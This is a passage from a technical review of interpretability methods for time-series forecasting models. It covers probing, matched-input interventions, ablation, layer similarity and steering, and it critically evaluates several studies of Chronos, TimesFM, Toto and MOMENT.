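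even though the individual parts have nothing in common. The distance between the vectors would expose the problem in this example, because the sum is about twice as long as the third vector. Pandey and colleagues also measured relative distances, and found a much higher one for waves mixed with a level shift than for other pairs.

High cosines between unrelated inputs are common in other networks. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that the average cosine between two random words is close to 1 in the last layer of the language model GPT-2. He therefore subtracted the average cosine of random pairs from his similarity measurements. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) reports average cosines between 0.69 and 0.99 for models of internet traffic.

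The choice of vector also matters. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared ten sentences on unrelated topics using vectors from one language model. Their average cosine similarity was 0.9999 with one kind of internal state, but 0.453 with the model's averaged outputs.

The evidence for time series is only indirect. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) showed that the vectors entering models such as Chronos and Chronos-Bolt occupy fewer directions than those in a language model. This makes high cosines more likely, but Pandey and colleagues used averaged hidden states from later in the network, where the typical cosine could be different.

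If a mixture is made by addition, a network that passed its input through unchanged would score a perfect 1, because the raw mixture is exactly the sum of the two raw series. The unrelated-pair control and the raw-input baseline would both take little compute, and without them the cosines are weak evidence that the networks combine patterns meaningfully.

### Aionoscope: knowing that a wave is present, but not where it peaks

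Chemeris and colleagues trained probes on mixtures from the start. Their July 2026 test, Aionoscope, uses the generator described earlier and covers 37 pretrained systems, with 65,536 training series and ten test sets of the same size. At each layer, one set of probes predicts which components are present. Another predicts 34 parameters, such as the frequency of a wave or the time of a spike, and is scored only on series that contain the relevant component.

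The score for detecting a component is the probability that a series with the component gets a higher value than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives averages over series with one, two and three components. TiConvNext applies an image network to a picture of the series, and MantisV2 is a small model designed for classification.

| Source of the probe's input | Which components are present | Parameter values (R²) |
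|---|---|---|
| TiConvNext | 0.979 | 0.419 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.963 | 0.365 |
| TimesFM | 0.961 | 0.381 |
| MantisV2 | 0.959 | 0.689 |
| Toto | 0.957 | 0.552 |
| Simple statistics of short windows | 0.842–0.874 | 0.274–0.525 |
| The true labels and parameters | 1.000 | 0.999 |

A probe can detect which components are present from the hidden states of nearly all the pretrained systems. Parameter values are much harder to recover. The scores of Chronos-2 and TimesFM fall within the range that simple statistics reach at different series lengths. The probe recovers the parameters almost perfectly when it receives them directly, so a fault in the probe software doesn't explain the low scores.

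The average also hides large differences between parameters. With three components present, the median system had an R² of 0.907 for the frequency of a sine wave, 0.349 for its amplitude and 0.023 for its phase. It scored 0.629 for the slope of a line, 0.579 for the size of a level change and 0.297 for the timing of that change. For a spike, it scored 0.161 for timing and −0.014 for height. If the scores for a load series were similar, the engineer could learn the length of the daily cycle from the hidden states but not the hour of the peak.

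Phase is hard to probe partly because the probe has to predict the angle itself. Phases of 0.01 and 6.27 radians describe almost the same wave, but as numbers they are far apart. If the hidden states held sin φ and cos φ exactly, and nothing else about the phase φ, the best linear probe would reach an R² of only 6/π², or about 0.61. The median R² of 0.023 is well below this ceiling, so the choice of target can't be the whole explanation.

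Averaging over patches removes more information. A number that is 1 in the patch with the spike and 0 in the other 125 has an average of 1/126 wherever the spike occurs, so the average shows that there is a spike but not when it occurs. Chemeris and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a failure of this particular readout. A probe might do better if it kept the patches separate or used a different layer, since in 33 of the 37 systems the last layer was not always the best for parameters.

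The scores are a poor guide to which model is best, because the data was sampled 500 times per second, much faster than the data most forecasting models are trained on, and the models received series of different lengths. The baselines also don't include untrained copies of the models, so they can't show how much pretraining contributed.

The good results for frequency conflict with those of Pandey and colleagues, who found spectral patterns among the hardest. The two studies used different signals, models and scores, so both could be right. Pagani and colleagues tried a simpler task, sorting pure waves into frequency bands using the hidden states of the smallest Chronos-Bolt. Their probes were almost perfect in all four decoder blocks and failed on random labels, as they should. The probes were less accurate at some frequencies, including the one at which exactly one cycle fits into each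 16-value patch.

The same model's forecasts of these waves had roughly the right frequency only for periods longer than about 20 steps, and failed completely for periods shorter than about 4. Its hidden states still separated slow waves from fast ones almost perfectly, even over ranges where the forecasts had the wrong frequency.

### An audit of Toto on server data

Artificial series have exact labels but may be unlike the data that people want to forecast. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (Mavani, Atri and Ji, October 2026) audits Datadog's Toto on real measurements from servers. The measurements come from BOOM, a benchmark of 2,807 series with about 350 million readings in total. The researchers gave the first open version of Toto 1,024 readings at a time, in 16 patches of 64.

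The probing experiments tested whether four labels could be recovered from the hidden states. *Cadence* is whether the interval between readings is short or medium; series with long intervals were left out because they had too few readings. *Metric type* is whether the numbers are a current level, a rate or a distribution. *Domain* is whether the numbers come from an application, a database or infrastructure. *Cardinality* is the number of variables recorded together, grouped into four ranges.

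The researchers divided the series at random five times, each time using 500 for training, 421 for choosing the layer and position to probe, and 422 for testing. No series appeared in more than one group within a division. They compared Toto with:

- a linear probe on six statistics of the last patch, such as its mean and its share of zeros
- four models trained from scratch on the raw window, namely a convolutional network, a Fourier-based network, a small Transformer, and boosted decision trees with 15 hand-designed inputs
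- Toto with random weights
- Toto with its 12 trained blocks in shuffled order
- a probe trained on shuffled labels, as an estimate of chance.

The scores below combine precision and recall, averaged over the classes and the five divisions.

| Label | Toto | Best raw-window model | Six statistics | Random weights | Shuffled blocks | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 0.766 | 0.633 | 0.409 | 0.547 | 0.567 | 0.486 |
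| Metric type | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.347 | 0.398 | 0.420 | 0.321 |
| Domain | 0.484 | 0.482 | 0.371 | 0.362 | 0.394 | 0.317 |
| Cardinality | 0.471 | 0.961 | 0.635 | 0.250 | 0.428 | 0.217 |

Toto beat all four raw-window models on cadence and metric type in all five divisions. Training accounts for most of this success, since Toto with random weights achieved about a fifth of the trained model's gain over shuffled labels on cadence and about a third on metric type. The six statistics did worse than chance on cadence, so beating this weak baseline would be little evidence that Toto encodes cadence.

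Probes on Toto's hidden states predict which domain the data came from better than probes on its untrained copy, but boosted trees trained on the raw windows do just as well. Without the raw-window comparison, Toto's lead might have been mistaken for evidence that its hidden states are especially informative about domain.

Toto lost by a wide margin on cardinality, the number of variables. The three neural raw-window models receive each variable in its own channel, with empty channels filled with zeros, so they can count the variables almost directly. The selected Toto probe reads an average over all variables, which contains no explicit count. This difference doesn't fully explain the result, because the boosted trees and the six statistics also had no explicit count and still beat Toto.

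Some labels overlap because certain metric types are more common in certain domains, so Mavani and colleagues repeated the comparison within narrower groups. Among infrastructure series that record a current level, Toto scored 0.697 on cadence, compared with 0.586 for random weights. Toto also kept its lead on metric type in a similar test. Each class had fewer than 30 test series, and the researchers did not retrain the raw-window models for these groups.

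Even the clear result for cadence shows at most that cadence is easier to extract from Toto's hidden states than from the raw window. Toto computes those states from the window, so they can't contain information about the series that the window lacks. The raw-window models had only 500 series to learn from, and they might close the gap with more. Datadog trained Toto on its own server data, and Mavani and colleagues could not determine whether that data overlapped with BOOM.

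MOMENT gave a similar pattern with smaller margins. It scored 0.632 on cadence, for example, compared with 0.556 for its untrained copy.

The researchers also tested whether a probe fitted on server data works on other data. The probe predicted *coordination*, the extent to which the variables in a series move in the same direction at once. Without refitting, it had an average R² of −0.94 across 11 forecasting datasets on subjects such as electricity prices and sales, which is worse than always guessing the average coordination. Toto may still represent coordination in those datasets, but not in a form that this probe could detect.

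### The donor exchange

Mavani and colleagues then tested whether a change in the probe's reading changes the forecast. They used another property, *future burstiness*, which is the largest departure from the context's median over the next 64 readings, relative to the usual spread of the series. If the forecast responds to this property, it should become spikier when burstiness rises.

They chose 40 windows followed by calm readings in each of the five divisions and mixed the last layer's hidden states h with those of another series, the donor:

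h′ = (1 − β)h + βh_donor

with β set to 0.25, 0.5 or 1. One donor came from the burstiest quarter of the windows, and the other was chosen at random. The probe's reading was higher with the bursty donor for 65.5% of the targets on average. If the forecast followed, it should also have been spikier with the bursty donor more than half the time. The actual shares were 48%, 43% and 39% for the three values of β.

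The exchange therefore changed the probe's reading without consistently moving the forecast in the same direction. But it is a weak test of what Toto uses, because the probe barely recovered future burstiness, with an R² of 0.106 compared with 0.111 for the six statistics. The probe gave the bursty donor a higher reading than the random donor 65.5% of the time. A perfect probe would have done so about 88% of the time, because a random donor is sometimes burstier. The donors also differed in ways other than burstiness.

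The researchers' measure of the forecast could also have hidden an effect. They drew 16 possible futures and took the median at each step. If each future has a spike at a different time, the median has none. More burstiness might then show up in the width of the forecast band.

A similar exchange in MOMENT used random donors that resembled the bursty ones in other respects. The probe's reading again moved as intended, but the forecast error fell for only 37% to 41% of the targets. MOMENT's burstiness probe was even weaker, with an R² of 0.015. Neither exchange tested cadence or metric type, the labels that can be read best from Toto's hidden states, so it is still unknown whether Toto uses them in forecasting.

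### What a probe score allows one to claim

A good score on new series supports the claim that a linear rule can predict the property from this layer for similar series. If the score is also higher than those of strong models trained on the raw input, the network has made the property easier to extract than it was for those models. If it is higher than the score from an untrained copy of the network, training helped make the property easier to extract. Mavani and colleagues recommend claiming only what the completed comparisons support.

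None of these comparisons shows that the forecast uses the property. Suppose the last hidden state holds two numbers, the slope s and the latest value y, and the output layer computes the forecast as 0 · s + 1 · y. A probe recovers the slope perfectly, but changing s has no effect on the forecast. The same thing happens in a real network whenever the output doesn't depend on the direction the probe reads. Across nine forecasting models, Yang and colleagues found that recoverable properties don't consistently affect the forecast as they should.

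A low probe score is just as easy to overinterpret as a high one. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the middle layers, probes could recover little of the count from the hidden states for the parts of the image that contained objects, but replacing those states changed the answer. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the states for those parts, but replacing them no longer changed the answer. An investigator who chose a layer by its probe score would therefore have missed the layers where these states affected the answer.

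## Controlled changes to the signal: does the forecast follow?

A more direct way to find out whether a forecast depends on a signal property is to change that property in the input. The investigator generates two artificial histories, xᴬ and xᴮ, that share the same noise and differ only in that property. Their futures, yᴬ and yᴮ, give the change that a correct forecast should show:

change implied by the law: Δy = yᴮ − yᴬ

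forecast response: Δŷ = F(xᴮ) − F(xᴬ)

Here F(x) is the model's forecast from history x. In the artificial two-week load series, for example, raising the slope from 0.1 to 0.2 gigawatts a day should raise the forecast of the next evening's peak by about 1.5 gigawatts.

Small effects are easier to see when the original and changed histories share the same noise. Suppose each history has 256 readings scattered around a line with a standard deviation of 10, and the changed history's slope is higher by 0.02 per step. If the noise is drawn separately for each history, the difference between the two fitted slopes has a standard error of 0.012, more than half the effect. Sharing the noise removes this error, so the difference is exactly 0.02.

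The design also works for outside variables. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) simulates each future twice with the same noise and adds a fixed amount to one outside variable in the second run. For its real dataset, which has no second run, it concludes that the models' what-if answers can't be validated as effects. An engineer who raises tomorrow's temperature in the input to a demand forecast learns how the forecast responds, which may differ from how actual demand would respond.

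### Six patterns and two models

Jander and colleagues applied this idea to Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, the predecessor of TimesFM-3. They gave each model 200 values and had it forecast the next 200. They used six patterns and varied one property of each across six settings, with 50 noise sequences per setting. They measured that property in both the history and the forecast.

| Pattern | Property varied | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-2.5 |
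|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | Average step, −0.05 to 0.05 | Close to the history | Too close to zero |
| First-order autoregression | Persistence, −0.5 to 0.98 | Nearly flat forecast | Nearly flat forecast |
| Sine wave | Wavelength, 5 to 100 steps | Kept throughout | Kept throughout |
| Zigzag (regime switch) | Steps between turns, 5 to 100 | Lost from 50 | Lost from 25 |
| Build-up and reset | Height of the reset, 5 to 100 | Mostly kept | Smoothed from 25, lost from 50 |
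| Fractional Brownian motion | Tendency of rises to follow rises | Too smooth | Too smooth |

The result for sine waves is the clearest, although the measurement is coarse for long waves. It uses the strongest frequency in the forecast's spectrum, and a spectrum computed over 200 steps includes only frequencies that fit a whole number of cycles into those steps. Any forecast wavelength from about 80 to 133 steps would therefore be measured as 100 steps. A wavelength of 5 steps is measured to within about 1%.

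Both models failed to continue the zigzag when it turned every 50 steps. That pattern repeats every 100 steps, so the history contains two full cycles, the same number as for the longest sine wave, which both models did continue. The number of visible cycles therefore can't be the whole explanation. With 100 steps between turns, the history contains only one turn, so no forecaster could know when to expect the next. Jander and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the failure is caused by the length of the stretches between turns or the number of turns.

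Other entries in the table are less reliable. The published settings for the build-up pattern don't fit its results, because a series that gains 0.2 per step plus a little noise would climb from zero to only about 48 in 200 steps and never reach the threshold of 50. In the random walks, the steps have a standard deviation of 1, so the average step over 200 values has a standard error of 0.07. This is larger than any drift in the test, so most of the observed drift in any one history is due to chance. Given the range of drifts in the test, the best forecast would continue only about a sixth of the observed drift. TimesFM-2.5's pull towards zero may well produce better forecasts, although it counts against the model in this comparison.

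Jander and colleagues suggest that the training data explains the pattern of successes and failures, since both models learned from many trends and cycles. They didn't test this by retraining a model.

### When a flat forecast is right

Their broadest finding is that both models overestimate persistence. For the autoregressions, they fitted the coefficient ρ to each history and each forecast, and in most settings ρ was higher for the forecast. They advise against using either model for this pattern.

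A smooth forecast of a jagged series can be correct. If ρ is 0.6 and the latest value is 1 unit above the mean, the best forecast is 0.6 above the mean one step later, then 0.36, 0.216, 0.130 and 0.078. The history is jagged because each step adds new noise, which nobody can forecast.

Fitting ρ to this ideal curve would still give 0.6, since each value is 0.6 times the one before, but small errors in the forecast can change the fit a lot. After ten steps the ideal curve has almost reached the mean, and the other 190 steps contain only the small wobbles the network produces. Suppose the latest value is 1.25 above the mean, a typical distance for this process, and the forecast adds a slow wave with an amplitude of 0.1, a tenth of the noise. The fitted persistence is then about 0.8. If ρ is 0, the ideal forecast is a flat line, which has no persistence to estimate. The high values could therefore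 come from a real misjudgment of persistence or from wobbles too small to matter to anyone using the forecast.

### Scoring against an ideal forecaster

Yang and colleagues avoid this problem in *Dynamical Parameters* by comparing each model with a forecaster that is given the law. They tested nine models, usually with 256 past values, a 16-step horizon and 32,768 matched pairs for each size of change. For autoregressions, they set future noise to zero in both series of a pair, so the target is fully predictable. For instance, if both histories end 2 units above the mean and ρ rises from 0.6 to 0.65, the forecast should be higher by 0.10, 0.125, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08 at the first five steps.

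Their main score, the *aligned gain*, measures how much of the implied change appears in the forecast:

u = ⟨C(Δŷ), C(Δy)⟩ / |C(Δy)|²

C subtracts the average over the horizon, and the angle brackets multiply two changes step by step and add up the products. Suppose the law implies changes of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the forecast changes by 3, 3.5, 4 and 4.5, its changes rise half as steeply, so the gain is 0.5. Changes of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give a gain of −1. Changes of 2, 1, 2 and 5 give a gain of 1 despite having the wrong shape, so the researchers also report the error of the whole curve.

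Even a perfect forecaster can't always reach 1, because a short, noisy history may not reveal the property precisely. The *conditional reference* is the best possible forecast for someone who knows the law m and details η such as the noise level, but who must still estimate the property in question from the history:

F*(x) = E[y | x, m, η]

Yang and colleagues average a model's gain over changes of several sizes, then divide the result by the same average for the conditional reference. For persistence, the reference's average gain is only 0.76, so Chronos-2's final score of 0.79 corresponds to an unadjusted gain of about 0.60.

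TimesFM-2.5 scores 0.82 on persistence. When persistence changes, the two models in Jander and colleagues' study respond in the right direction, with about four-fifths of the ideal strength. They could still overestimate persistence by a constant amount, but this result gives no reason to avoid them for such series.

The same idea applies to probes. *Accessibility* is

D = r / r*

where r is the correlation between a linear probe's estimates and the true values, and r* is the correlation for the best estimate that anyone could make from the history, given the law and the other details. A value of 1 means that the probe recovers the property as well as the history allows.

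### Recoverable properties with weak responses

Seven properties and nine models give 63 combinations. The median response was only 0.46 of the reference, although accessibility was above 0.95 in 42 combinations. Of those 42, 20 had a response below 0.5, and in five of these the forecast moved in the wrong direction. The table gives accessibility, then response, for four of the models.

| Property | Chronos-2 | TimesFM-3 | Toto | Timer-XL |
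|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of a trend | 1.00 / 0.91 | 0.37 / 1.01 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 1.00 / −0.82 |
| Frequency of a wave | 0.80 / 0.64 | 0.76 / 0.46 | 0.69 / 0.35 | 0.62 / 0.05 |
| Persistence | 0.97 / 0.79 | 0.97 / 0.85 | 0.97 / 0.78 | 0.96 / 0.74 |
| Growth rate of an S-shaped curve | 0.99 / 1.10 | 0.99 / 2.33 | 0.99 / 1.53 | 0.99 / 0.43 |
| Decay rate of a fading wave | 1.00 / 1.06 | 0.99 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 1.12 | 0.99 / 0.46 |
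| Persistence from one season to the next | 0.93 / 0.71 | 0.93 / 0.57 | 0.88 / 0.47 | 0.84 / 0.23 |
| Width of a pulse | 0.99 / 0.62 | 0.99 / 0.33 | 0.99 / 0.42 | 0.98 / 0.20 |

The overall median combines models that differ widely. The median response across the seven properties is 0.78 to 0.85 for Chronos-2, Toto and the two versions of TimesFM, but at most 0.36 for the other five, which include a Moirai model with 14 million parameters and TTM-R2, with fewer than one million. The gap between recoverability and response is much narrower in the stronger models but remains. For example, a probe recovers the width of a pulse from TimesFM-3 almost perfectly, yet the forecast shows a third of the ideal response.

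Three models respond to trends in reverse: a steeper rise in the history makes them forecast a shallower rise or a steeper fall. The effect is most extreme in Timer-XL, which tends to forecast that a rise will turn into a fall. A probe on its hidden states identifies 96% of trends correctly, so the model does distinguish trends from other patterns.

Probing a model's hidden states may reveal little about how its forecast responds to a change in the signal. TimesFM-2.5 has two outputs that use the same hidden states, one trained to forecast the median and the other the mean. The response to slope was 0.92 for the median and 0.65 for the mean, but a probe on the shared hidden states would give the same score for both.

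Poor forecasting explains only part of the gap. Yang and colleagues selected the 49 combinations in which the model's forecasts beat a simple baseline for that law. This raised the median gain from 0.42 to 0.64, before any adjustment for the reference, but five of the 49 gains were still negative. Accessibility is a better guide when it varies between models. For the frequency of a wave, models with higher accessibility generally responded more strongly (rank correlation 0.92).

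The size of the gap also depends on the scoring. Because C removes the average change, the gain doesn't measure whether the forecast's average level moved by the right amount. Without that step, the median gain rises from 0.42 to 0.84. A grid operator who cares mainly about the level of demand over the next four hours would therefore find the models more responsive than the lower figure indicates. For pulse width, the reference is also given the time of the peak. If it had to estimate that time from the history, its gain would fall from 0.98 to 0.77, and Chronos-2's score would rise from 0.62 to roughly 0.79.

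High gains can also be misleading. A forecaster that copies the last 16 values would score a perfect 1 on slope, because the copied stretch has the right slope and the scoring ignores its wrong level. Chronos-2's 0.91 on slope therefore doesn't show that it estimates a slope and extends it. Copying wouldn't give the right response to a change in frequency, because the copied wave would generally start at the wrong point in its cycle.

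### How TimesFM-3 handles steep trends

TimesFM-3 has the opposite combination for trends, with an accessibility of 0.37 and a response of 1.01. Yang and colleagues traced this to its software, which fits a straight line by least squares when a trend is steep enough and subtracts it before the network receives the data. The software then extends the line into the future and adds it back to the network's forecast.

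In the test, this step never applied to slopes below 0.2 per time step and always applied to slopes above 0.3. A probe could recover almost nothing about the slope from the hidden states when the step applied, but accessibility was about 0.99 when it didn't. Switching the step off raised accessibility to at least 0.998 in every layer.

For steep trends, TimesFM-3 has an explicit coefficient, which is rare in a foundation model. An engineer with access to the code could read off the fitted slope, as with a classical forecaster. Someone who relied on probes alone would have wrongly concluded that the model barely registers steep trends.

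### Editing hidden states to produce the right response

For the weak responses, Yang and colleagues investigated whether the hidden states could support the right change at all. They calculated a matrix J that gives the effect of a small change in the hidden states on each of the 16 forecast steps. Then they found a small edit v that should produce the change implied by the law:

v = argmin |Jv − Δy|² + λ|v|²

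The second term keeps the edit small. They added a scaled version of v to the hidden states, ran the remaining layers and divided the resulting change by the scale. The median gain was 1.00, and the error over the whole curve was 6% of the implied change.

This success is weak evidence of how the models normally work. The edited states contain between 1,536 and 196,608 numbers, depending on the model, and the forecast has only 16, so some edit can produce almost any small change. The researchers also calculated each edit from the right answer. For persistence between seasons, they typically applied only about a tenth of the edit and scaled up the result, so the test didn't show that a full-sized edit would work.

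They also tested whether the edits for different histories share a few common directions. In the median case, 16 directions were enough to keep 90% of the effect. The median was also 16 when they paired each history with the implied change from a different one, so this result doesn't show that the directions are the part of the network that represents slope or frequency. The number of directions was the same for correct and shuffled targets in 51 of the 63 combinations, and the correct targets did clearly better in only six.

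The number 16 probably comes from the length of the forecast. Each edit is a combination of the 16 rows of J, one per forecast step, so if J is similar for different histories, about 16 directions are enough for any target, correct or not. Needing so few directions would then reflect how the later layers produce a forecast, and we couldn't use it to locate any particular property. Longer forecasts may be more informative. In a separate test, correct targets needed fewer directions than random ones in 31% of runs with 16 steps and in 81% of runs with 64 steps.

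The researchers next compared the required edit with how the hidden states change when a property of the input history is changed. The median cosine between the two was only 0.028. Measured by squared length, 99.6% of the change caused by the input lay in directions that, to a first approximation, don't affect the forecast. Yang and colleagues conclude that changing the input often doesn't move the hidden states in the direction that would produce the right response.

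These two figures are weaker evidence than they seem. In a state of 10,240 numbers, the median size among the nine models, a random change would have 99.8% of its squared length outside any given 16 directions. And if only 0.4% of a change's squared length can affect the forecast, its cosine with the required edit can't exceed √0.004, or about 0.06, even when the forecast responds perfectly. The median gain of 0.28, calculated by multiplying the changes in the hidden states by J, is better evidence for the conclusion. That calculation leaves out anything that bypasses the hidden states, such as a change in the standard deviation that the software uses to restore the units.

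A further experiment tested edits made without knowing the right answer for the history being edited. A linear model that predicted each edit from the unedited hidden states reached a median gain of 0.58. Using one fixed direction for every history gave only 0.23, even though the researchers calculated that direction, and the size of each edit, from the right answers. In a smaller test on 16 combinations, moving the hidden states along a direction taken from a probe gave a gain of only 0.03. The direction a probe uses to read a property can therefore be nearly useless for changing the forecast. This matters for *steering*, which means adding a chosen vector to hidden states to change the output.

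### Trends and waves added to real data

Artificial series are cleaner than real measurements, so Yang and colleagues also added trends and sine waves to real series. The two series in each pair had the same real background and differed only in the added component. On ETTh1, a set of hourly measurements from an electricity transformer, a probe's estimates of the added property had a median correlation of 0.94 with the true values. The gain was 0.36 for waves and −0.50 for trends.

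The forecast responded better to stronger components. When the added wave was a quarter as large as the background's own variation, the gain was 0.09, and when the two were equally large it was 0.67. For trends, the gain improved from −1.40 to −0.62 but stayed negative. On other backgrounds, the gain for the strongest trend was positive, at 0.89 on electricity data and 0.71 on weather data.

The negative gains on ETTh1 may not all be mistakes. The scoring assumes that the added trend continues, but nothing in the input marks the trend as added. If slow rises in electrical transformer readings usually reverse, forecasting a reversal is reasonable. The artificial series came with an ideal forecaster that could show whether such a forecast was an error. Real backgrounds have no ideal forecaster, so this test is better evidence that the response depends on the surrounding data than of how large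 the errors are.

### Elementary patterns that models forecast poorly

Matched pairs measure how a forecast changes, but the original forecast may already be wrong. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests forecast accuracy with SimpleTimeBench, a collection of 28 elementary processes. Each process has 1,024 series of 256 values. The model receives the first 208 values of a series and forecasts the remaining 48.

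Chronos-2 forecasts some of these patterns very well. Its error on straight lines is 1% of the error from always forecasting the historical mean, and on sawtooth waves it is 3%. On exponential growth the error rises to 24%, and the true curve moves almost twice as much per step as the forecast. On a chirp, a wave whose frequency keeps changing, Chronos-2 does slightly worse than forecasting the mean.

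Ghoroghchian and colleagues attribute part of the trouble to a bias towards the historical mean. Their evidence is how often a forecast falls on the same side of the true value as the mean, for which 0.5 is ideal. Chronos-2 averages 0.69 on trends and periodic signals, Toto 0.66 and Moirai 0.80. But Chronos-2 scores 0.98 on straight lines, where its forecasts are almost perfect and only slightly too low, because the measure counts how often forecasts fall short, not by how much. For exponential growth, the shortfall is large enough to matter. Further training on exponential curves cut the error by more than half, so the model's scaling of its input doesn't make such growth impossible to forecast.

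Models can also fail after a series has stopped growing. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) generated series that grow and then level off near 200, and asked for a 48-step forecast from after the growth ended. TimesFM-3, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 all forecast a decline, to 128, 98 and 146 on average. TimesFM-3's scaled error was 8.37, compared with 1.11 for repeating the last season.

In one SimpleTimeBench test, a second series is an exact copy of the target but runs 48 steps ahead. The model receives only past values of both series, but the last 48 values of the copy are the target's next 48 values. On random walks, adding the copy only reduced Chronos-2's error from 1.02 to 0.98 times the error of repeating the latest value. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues instead supplied the target's future values as known future values of the second series, aligned with the steps to be forecast, the model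 reproduced them almost perfectly. Evidently, it can copy from another series at the same time step but has trouble when the copy is shifted.

The Delaware River provides a natural version of this test, because changes in its flow at Montague, New Jersey, reach Trenton about 14 hours later. Adding the upstream readings reduced the error in forecasting the flow at Trenton by 6% for Chronos-2 and by 24% for DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters. The comparison favours DLinear, which trained on this river and could learn the delay from months of data, whereas Chronos-2 had to infer it from the context. Their final scaled errors were also almost equal, at 6.69 for DLinear and 6.74 for Chronos-2. Ghoroghchian and colleagues didn't probe the hidden states, so it is unclear whether Chronos-2 fails to detect the delay or detects it but doesn't use it.

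## Editing and removing parts of the model

Changing the Delaware River data can't easily show whether Chronos-2 fails to detect the delay or detects it but doesn't use it, because a new input alters everything the network computes. An investigator can instead keep the input fixed and change one part of the computation. *Ablation* removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero. *Activation patching* replaces a component's output with its output on another series. *Steering* adds a chosen vector to the hidden states. Everything computed before the edit stays the same, so any difference in the forecast comes from the edit.

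An edit can also create hidden states that no real series would produce. Suppose the last hidden state holds two numbers, a and b, and the output layer forecasts a + b, but b is zero for every series the model is likely to receive. Adding 3 to b raises the forecast by 3, even though b normally contributes nothing. A successful edit therefore shows that changing a direction can change the output, but not that the model normally uses that direction. Yang and colleagues give the same warning about their Jacobian-based edits, which could produce almost any small response they aimed for. Removing or replacing what the network itself computed gives better evidence of normal use, but it can mislead when several parts do the same job.

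### Layers that resemble one another

Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, looked for such duplication in MOMENT, Chronos and Moirai. They compared layers using *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. One layer's hidden states form a matrix X with a row for each series, and another layer's form a matrix Y. After subtracting each column's average,

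CKA = |XᵀY|² / (|XᵀX| |YᵀY|)

where |·| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if one layer is a rotated or rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if nothing in one correlates with anything in the other.

In the largest models, neighbouring layers formed blocks with high CKA, which the researchers picked out by eye. In MOMENT-Large, which has 24 layers, the blocks were layers 1–5, 9–18 and 19–23. In the 24-layer encoder of Chronos-Large, they were layers 1–4, 5–9, 10–13 and 15–22. Two other similarity measures gave similar patterns.

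High similarity doesn't mean a layer does nothing. Each layer adds its result to the hidden states it receives, so neighbouring layers share most of their content. CKA also depends mainly on the numbers that vary most. Suppose a hidden state holds two unrelated numbers with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and a later layer erases the second. CKA between the two layers is 10,000/(√10,001 × 100), or about 0.99995, even if the erased number was the period of the series.

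Removing layers is a more direct test. Wiliński and colleagues kept the first and last layer of each block and skipped the layers between them. The table gives MOMENT's mean squared error when it fills in masked stretches of a series without further training.

| Dataset | Full model | Block 3 thinned (3 layers removed) | All blocks thinned (14 layers removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.371 | 0.424 | 0.673 |
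| Electricity | 0.250 | 0.327 | 0.819 |
| Traffic | 0.790 | 0.940 | 1.633 |
| Exchange rates | 0.034 | 0.027 | 0.067 |
| Weather | 0.079 | 0.074 | 0.120 |

Thinning the third block lowered the error on three of nine datasets and raised it on the other six. Thinning all three blocks raised the error on every dataset, by 39% to 228%.

Further training on each dataset closed most of the gap in error between the thinned and full models. On 96-step forecasts for ETTh1, for example, the thinned model had an error of 0.388, compared with 0.385 for the full model. The remaining layers can evidently be trained to compensate for the missing ones, but this doesn't mean the missing layers did nothing. Thinning all the blocks removed 52.7% of the weights but cut the time per sample by only 5%, from 20.88 to 19.82 milliseconds.

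Chronos-Large was more robust to losing a few layers. Removing the three inner layers of its second block lowered its scaled error on 18 of 27 forecasting datasets, but removing all 13 inner layers raised the error on 22. Wiliński and colleagues did not compare these results with removing the same number of layers at random, so it is unclear how well CKA identifies layers a model doesn't need.

### Steering towards a trend or a wave

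The same researchers then tried to add patterns to a model's output. They generated flat series, rising lines and sine waves, and measured how well each layer and patch separated two classes, such as flat series (c) and waves (s):

(μₛ − μ_c)² / (σₛ² + σ_c²)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the hidden states in each class. In MOMENT, the first and last patches were enough to distinguish rising lines from falling ones, but distinguishing waves from flat series required the whole window.

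To build a steering vector for layer i, they took the median hidden states of the waves and subtracted those of the flat series. They then added the difference Sᵢ while the model processed a new series:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + λSᵢ

Sᵢ contains a separate vector for each patch, and λ sets the strength of the edit. With λ = 1 in MOMENT and about 0.1 in Chronos, a flat input produced a wavy output. Vectors made from rising lines added a trend, and a mixture of the two kinds of vector added both waves and a trend. These effects were consistent across series generated with different random seeds. Using means instead of medians made no noticeable difference. Editing a single patch or time step was not enough to produce the effects, and values of λ above 2 could produce meaningless output.

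The charts look convincing, but for MOMENT the published settings make success almost automatic. All the waves had an amplitude of 50, a period of 128 steps and the same starting phase, and differed only in their level. MOMENT's normalisation removes the level, so every wave became the same input and every flat series became a row of zeros. At the first edited layer, with λ = 1, the edit gives

h_flat + (h_wave − h_flat) = h_wave

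The edit replaces the flat series' hidden states with those of one particular wave. The later layers can then be expected to output a wave, so the result doesn't show that MOMENT has a general direction for "periodic". The replacement would also explain why editing a single patch failed, since each patch's vector supplies only its own piece of the wave.

The Chronos result is less automatic, because Chronos keeps the level and only a tenth of the vector was needed. But the researchers judged the forecasts from charts and did not measure whether the added trend had a predictable slope. Yang and colleagues did measure responses, and they got almost none of the intended change when they used a probe's direction.

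Wiliński and colleagues also tested steering on real heartbeats from ECG5000, a public set of recordings. They computed the difference between MOMENT's hidden states for abnormal and normal beats, then added it to the hidden states of 30 normal beats. A separate classifier trained on MOMENT's hidden states labeled all 30 as normal before steering and as abnormal afterward.

A linear classifier shows why this is a weak test. It scores a beat as w · h + b, and adding the difference between the class averages, m_abnormal − m_normal, raises the average score of the normal beats to exactly

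w · m_abnormal + b

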